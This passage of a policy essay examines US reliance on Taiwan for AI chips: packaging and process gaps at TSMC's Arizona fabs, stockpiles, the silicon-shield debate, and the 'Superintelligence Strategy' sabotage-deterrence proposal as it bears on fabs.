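The Blackwell dies made in Arizona go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, listed this as one of the main gaps in the American supply chain, and it was still true in December. TSMC does almost all of the world's advanced packaging, according to CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026). TSMC's own packaging plants in Arizona should open by 2028, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, is building another plant nearby that is due to open at about the same time. Until then, a blockade would leave Arizona with dies it could not easily turn into AI chips. Intel packages chips in New Mexico, but moving a chip to another company's packaging method usually requires changing the chip's design.

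New manufacturing processes also come from Taiwan. TSMC prefers to introduce them near its research laboratories, and Taiwanese rules require its overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind, according to SETN. The Arizona fab is about two generations behind and will still be in 2027, but it could keep using its existing processes in a cutoff. A Blackwell chip is far better than anything Huawei makes, so a few years without a new process would be tolerable. A longer interruption would be more serious, because the United States would have to depend on Intel for new processes or rebuild TSMC's research organisation.

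Finding engineers is harder than putting up buildings. In 2023 TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled workers for a delay to its first Arizona fab, and it brought in experienced staff from Taiwan. It employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona and will need about 18,000 for the full plan. David Feith, a former US National Security Council official, has warned that permits and labour restrictions could hold Taiwanese companies back (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). Permits don't seem to have delayed the fourth fab for long. TSMC was still applying for them in January 2026, according to a copy of its earnings call on SemiWiki, and had started early construction by April.

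Memory and materials would still come largely from Asia. Even Micron, the one American supplier of high-bandwidth memory, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Feith would also move the production of circuit boards and older kinds of chips, which a server needs as much as it needs the processor. An Arizona fab would still be useful, but buying fabs alone, as the premise proposes, would leave the United States dependent on Taiwan for finished AI chips.

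### Three different goals

The programme could have any of three goals, and whether it is succeeding depends on which one it has. The paper's metric, the domestic share of high-end AI chips, suits only the most ambitious of them.

The goal is to make all AI chips at home, which no country is close to doing or even planning to do. TSMC intends to build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere in the next few years, so most of its new capacity will be in Taiwan. A country could spend hundreds of billions of dollars and still make well below half of its AI chips at home.

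A more modest goal is to make enough to get through a cutoff. What matters then is how many finished chips a country could produce each month without Taiwan, and the scarcest component sets that number:

usable output = min(dies, packaging, memory)

If a country can make dies for 12 chips, package 2 and obtain memory for 10, it can finish only 2 chips. All 12 could still count toward the paper's percentage.

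The percentage can also be too pessimistic, because a government could redirect fabs in an emergency. A wafer holds about 60 Blackwell-size dies, and each Blackwell chip contains two. If Arizona devoted all 30,000 wafers a month to these dies and only half the dies worked, it could make 450,000 chips a month, or 5.4 million a year. A Blackwell chip is considerably faster than an H100, but even if each counted as only one H100, a year's output would be more than twice China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

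Such a switch would take months, stop production for Apple and other customers, and help little without packaging and memory. Still, the possibility suggests that the United States could survive a cutoff with far fewer fabs than it would need for self-sufficiency. The next billion dollars of subsidy would probably help more if spent on packaging than on another fab.

The remaining goal is to spread production among allies, which the paper's metric does not measure. A chip made in Japan or South Korea would be just as useful as an American one if Taiwan were under blockade and other sea routes stayed open.

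### Other manufacturers and stockpiles

Samsung, which makes both processors and memory, is the most obvious alternative to TSMC. It is building a fab in Taylor, Texas, and agreed in 2025 to make AI chips there for Tesla under a $16.5 billion contract. TSMC plans to produce 3-nanometre chips in Japan from 2028. These sites protect best against a crisis confined to Taiwan. They would be less safe in a wider war, since CSIS's blockade war games included Chinese attacks on American bases in Japan.

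Intel does leading-edge process research in the United States, which TSMC's Arizona fabs do not. It began making chips on its newest process in Arizona in 2025, but it struggled that year to find large outside customers. Hendrycks complained that Intel doesn't make serious AI chips. That was a fair description of its products, but it is less persuasive as an objection to funding Intel, because a foundry only has to make other companies' designs. The government's stake gives Intel money, but it can't provide the record of reliable production that would persuade Nvidia to move a major chip there.

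New American fabs may not reduce dependence on TSMC as a company. Wei said in October that TSMC was considering sites in Texas and discussing a partnership with Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, but insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant, according to 张. TSMC would then make chips in more places, but its process research and much of its expertise would stay in Taiwan.

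Stockpiling is quicker than building factories, but it works poorly for AI chips. A chip in a warehouse does no computing and loses value as better ones appear, so companies have good reason to install it immediately. Rapid growth also shortens the time a reserve would last. In the earlier example, the West had 100 units of compute and was multiplying its stock by 2.5 each year, so it had added 60 units in the previous year. A reserve of half that, 30 units, would cover only about three and a half months of planned growth.

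A stockpile of dies, memory and packaging materials would make more sense than one of finished chips. It would cost less, and it could keep American packaging plants running through a blockade of a few months. But those plants would have to exist first, and the stockpile would not replace fabs destroyed in a war.

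## Whether making chips at home would make Taiwan less safe

Hendrycks and colleagues treat a war over Taiwan as a danger to the West's chip supply. They don't ask whether moving chip production elsewhere would make war more likely, and neither do most of their critics.

### How critics received the chip argument

Most of the debate about "Superintelligence Strategy" has concerned MAIM, its proposal for deterrence by threats of sabotage. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, treated the competitiveness pillar as the easy part. He thought essentially everyone could support domestic chip manufacturing in principle. Even Trump, who wanted to end the CHIPS Act, shared its goal. Mowshowitz called the pillar's military and economic suggestions uncontroversial, except for easier immigration for AI scientists, and found the section "somewhat tacked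 on".

Other reviewers concentrated on sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective, such as clear red lines and visible attacks. They judged that MAIM fails four of them and may fail the other three. They thought many of the proposals on competitiveness in *Superintelligence Strategy* were worth adopting, but did not mention Taiwan. In a later review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM would slow AI development by six months or more. That review mentions Taiwan once, in an aside saying that Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting over the island had already begun.

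AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is about how hard it is to see how much progress a rival has made. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* uses American efforts to deter an invasion of Taiwan as an example of how deterrence works, but doesn't discuss the island's chips.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a policy research organisation, also criticised the deterrence proposal. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several of their points about coercion, escalation and whether a threat of sabotage would deter anyone, but it doesn't mention Taiwan. The worries about Taiwan's safety come mainly from a wider argument over American chip policy, and people who hold them are not necessarily objecting to *Superintelligence Strategy*.

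### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the idea that Beijing hesitates to attack Taiwan because a war would cut off the chips China gets from the island, and that Washington is more willing to defend Taiwan because the United States needs its chips.

Some evidence supports the claim about Beijing. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) cites influential Chinese thinkers who consider TSMC when weighing the pros and cons of taking Taiwan. Trump went further and told Bloomberg that China would hesitate to bombard Taiwan because it didn't want to lose the chip plants. McKinney thinks this may be an overstatement, given the public evidence, but that it isn't foolish to consider.

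American export controls have already reduced what China stands to lose, though building fabs in America would not. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) point out in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that the controls have increasingly cut China off from Taiwan's leading-edge chips. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, sees signs that China already expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan's factories. She notes that a proposed Chinese ban on using overseas foundries would make little sense if Xi Jinping mainly wanted to capture TSMC.

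The controls have mostly removed the part of the economic deterrent that depends on China's access to AI chips. But they apply only to advanced chips and chipmaking tools. A war would also interrupt China's supply of ordinary chips and much of its foreign trade, so China still has an economic reason to avoid one.

The case against onshoring therefore depends mainly on how it would affect Washington's willingness to defend Taiwan. If American data centres could get their chips from Arizona, a president would have one less reason to risk a war with China. Chinese leaders might anticipate this and become bolder, even if the United States had decided to fight.

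One reply is that American dependence will not end soon. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told a forum in Taipei that, despite some rumours, making Blackwell wafers in Arizona did not mean the United States would stop needing Taiwan within 18 months. Fan reported that he expected the United States to rely heavily on the island's hardware industry for many years. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told the same forum that Taiwan's chip industry was having its best period ever. He called the claim that the United States was "hollowing out" the industry a political weapon.

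This reply is sound for the next few years, but it implies that the objection is partly right. If Taiwan is safe because onshoring will remain limited, successful onshoring could still make it less safe.

A better reply is that American support for Taiwan is older than TSMC. In 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons. In 1996, long before TSMC led the world in chipmaking, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area during a crisis over Chinese missile tests. Chips may have strengthened American support, but it also has other sources, including alliances in the region and opposition to changing borders by force.

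Dependence can also make a country less willing to resist. Suppose China blockades Taiwan and the supply of new AI chips stops. A president whose country has no other source would be under pressure to end the crisis quickly, perhaps on Beijing's terms, but could hold out if domestic production were enough to last a year or two. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, made a similar argument in September 2025, when he said the United States needed to produce at home about half of the chips it uses to be able to protect Taiwan.

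The likely fate of the fabs in a war strengthens this reply. Bloomberg Economics thinks fighting might wreck them, in which case the United States could not save its chip supply by going to war. Dependence therefore gives Washington a strong reason to prevent a war but a much weaker one to join a war that has already started, and Beijing has reason to take that difference into account. A modest amount of domestic capacity probably weakens the shield only slightly, and it could make an American promise to resist a blockade more believable. Near-complete independence would be a more serious loss for Taiwan, but nobody is close to it.

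### The closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are concerned about timing. The American lead in AI depends on chips from Taiwan, and they doubt that the United States can achieve meaningful independence from the island's chip industry before 2030. Until then, an attack that stopped production would greatly slow American AI. The same attack would have less effect once fabs elsewhere could meet more of the demand. This would give China a reason to act early, so onshoring might raise the risk at first and lower it in the long run.

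They see several political dates falling in the same period. Xi has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and a Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader. The United States and Taiwan both hold presidential elections in 2028. Some heads of American AI companies expect artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, within a few years.

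Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mention MAIM as an example of the nuclear-age comparisons that now shape the debate over AI, but they do not discuss the paper's case for domestic fabs. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that Washington's view of AI as a winner-takes-all race increases the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

If China waited while chip plants were built outside Taiwan, a cutoff would do less damage to the West. In the earlier example, a total cutoff left the West with 100 units of compute after a year instead of the planned 250, a shortfall of 60 percent. Suppose that plants outside Taiwan could supply 40 percent of the new chips, including packaging and memory. The completed Arizona site might meet roughly that share of American orders for the newest processes. The West would then add 60 units and reach 160, 36 percent below the plan.

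Waiting would therefore reduce the damage China could do by two-fifths, but a cutoff would still deprive the West of more than a third of the compute it expected to have. China's opportunity would shrink over many years rather than end on a particular date, so China would have less reason to rush.

China's own production also gives it a reason to wait. Huawei still produces so little AI compute that a cutoff now would slow the United States, but China would still need years to get ahead. If Chinese memory production improves greatly by 2030, a cutoff could benefit China more then, even with more fabs working in Arizona. The best time for China to act depends on whether its own output or Western output outside Taiwan grows faster. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick emphasise Western output and say less about China's.

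"Superintelligence Strategy" expects political considerations rather than AI to remain the primary factor in Beijing's choice about whether to act against Taiwan, above all the Communist Party's commitment to unification. It also lists reasons for Xi to hold back, including a fragile economy, corruption scandals in the military and the military's lack of combat experience. Chinese leaders may not believe that artificial general intelligence is close, and much of the country's effort goes into applying AI in areas such as robotics.

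The danger they describe is greatest if Beijing believes it is falling irrevocably behind. Events since August 2025 have made that belief less likely. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, and Hsiao writes that China appears to have narrowed the gap with leading American models since May. A government whose companies are keeping up has less reason to risk a war, though a chip shortage could still change its mind.

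Exaggerated promises about American fabs could make Taiwan less safe, because so much depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Trump has said he expects the United States to account for half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that Taiwanese investment will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage. If Beijing believed Trump's forecast, it would have a reason to move against Taiwan sooner, even though the forecast itself would not increase American chip production.

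None of this is a good reason to abandon the fabs, because without them China would keep the same opportunity indefinitely. But it strengthens the case for building packaging plants early, since American-made dies offer little protection while they still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. It also suggests that Taiwan most needs other forms of protection in the years before the Arizona site matures.

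### Fabs as targets for sabotage

The paper's deterrence pillar also creates a problem for its chip argument. This is an inference from the text, and Mowshowitz, Delaney and MIRI do not make it in their reviews.

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that a superpower will sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than accept a large disadvantage, and it lists fabs among the possible sites of sabotage. If that is right, Taiwan's fabs are an obvious target for as long as China trails the United States, because they supply nearly all of the chips that the American lead depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja came close to saying so in their reply to critics. As evidence that sabotage is feasible, they wrote that the best AI hardware comes through very fragile supply chains, which a powerful state could choose to cut for months or even years. A blockade of Taiwan would be the most direct way to cut them,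 and is one of the events that domestic fabs are supposed to guard against.

The best answer is that MAIM targets something narrower than an ordinary lead. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Destroying a fab would be a poor way to stop one, because the data centres running it would already have their chips and the loss of new supply would take months or years to matter. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that a state could simply disable the power plant next to a data centre. Such an attack would work faster and be far less destructive than a war over Taiwan.

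This answer works well for a project that is nearly complete, but less well for a state that wants to act early. MIRI argues that waiting for an intelligence recursion leaves almost no margin for error, and suggests that states set their red lines much earlier, for example at the fabrication of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. MIRI wants to prevent advanced AI from being developed anywhere, a goal Hendrycks and colleagues do not share. Still, under such a rule, a large American fab-building programme could itself be grounds for sabotage.

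Fabs in Arizona would be less exposed to Chinese coercion than fabs in Taiwan. China could interrupt Taiwan's trade with coast guard inspections, but it has no comparable way to interfere with Arizona, and an open attack there would be an attack on the United States. Covert sabotage would still be possible in both places.

That extra safety is a problem for MAIM, which depends on each side being able to disrupt the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI development in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Moving the chip supply out of China's reach is a mild form of hardening, because it gives China fewer ways to slow an American project without striking the United States directly. The problem is probably manageable, since data centres would still be vulnerable to cyberattacks and sabotage of their power supply. But the paper should have explained why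 securing the chip supply is acceptable when securing the data centres against a superpower may not be.

A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* asked whether MAIM implied that the United States should let China buy the newest AI chips, to keep the two sides in balance. Sales would reduce China's disadvantage and give it more to lose from a war over Taiwan, but they would also shrink the compute lead that *Superintelligence Strategy* argues for protecting. In the post, Hendrycks called denying chips to powerful states "worth considering", but said that the paper concentrated on keeping them from rogue states and non-state actors. That leaves open how large an American lead would be safe.

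### Other conclusions from the same dependence

People who agree that the United States relies heavily on Taiwan for AI chips disagree about what it should do. Lyle Goldstein's priority is to avoid a war. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), he welcomes TSMC's investment in Arizona but insists that protecting its factories in Taiwan cannot justify American military intervention. He fears the investment may come to look like "a large bribe" that ties the United States to the island's defence.

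This is almost the reverse of the usual worry about the shield, which is that American fabs make Washington less willing to fight. Goldstein's version is more plausible while the Arizona plants still need Taiwan for packaging and new processes, because a stoppage on the island would also disrupt them. It becomes less plausible as those plants become able to run without Taiwan. Fabs that could do so would suit his policy well, since they would let the United States stay out of a war without losing its chips. Whether staying out would be a benefit or a betrayal depends on whether the United States ought to defend Taiwan for other reasons.

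The Council on Foreign Relations article treats dependence as something Washington can use. Hsiao recommends making a business case for Taiwan's stability to both Americans and Beijing. Americans seem persuadable, because Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI all have a great deal to lose. Beijing would be harder to persuade. Hsiao herself writes that China wants unification regardless of any economic benefit, and that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance less for Beijing than for Washington. An appeal to China would have to focus on the damage a war would do to its whole economy, because China is already preparing to do without the chips.

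Feith told the forum in Taipei that the United States risked underinvesting in onshoring and that Taiwan risked underinvesting in its own defence. He thought Taiwan's spending on drones and other asymmetric weapons, which help a weaker side resist a stronger one, did not yet match its wealth or the danger it faces. He also wanted to onshore older kinds of chips, arguing that China could otherwise use its control of them for coercion, as it had with rare earths.

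Feith's proposal is the most convincing response to both the shield argument and the closing-window argument. If American fabs reduce the protection Taiwan gets from its chips, better defences can replace some of it, and drones can be delivered much sooner than a new fab can be built. But the approach is expensive, and it requires Taiwanese voters to accept higher military spending while their most valuable industry expands abroad.

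Taiwan's government has tried to keep as much of the shield as it can. Goldstein reports that its officials have been telling American foreign policy elites that "Taiwan is indispensable" to the US economy and security. The rule that keeps TSMC's overseas fabs a generation behind serves the same purpose. After Lutnick proposed dividing production equally, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said in October 2025 that her negotiators had never agreed to such a split and would not.

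Taipei nevertheless accepted the January 2026 trade deal and the US investment that came with it. The two positions are consistent if Taipei aims to let production abroad grow while keeping the newest processes and the research behind them in Taiwan. That policy would be a much greater obstacle to complete American self-sufficiency than to making enough chips in the United States to get through a blockade, because chips one generation old would still be far better than none.
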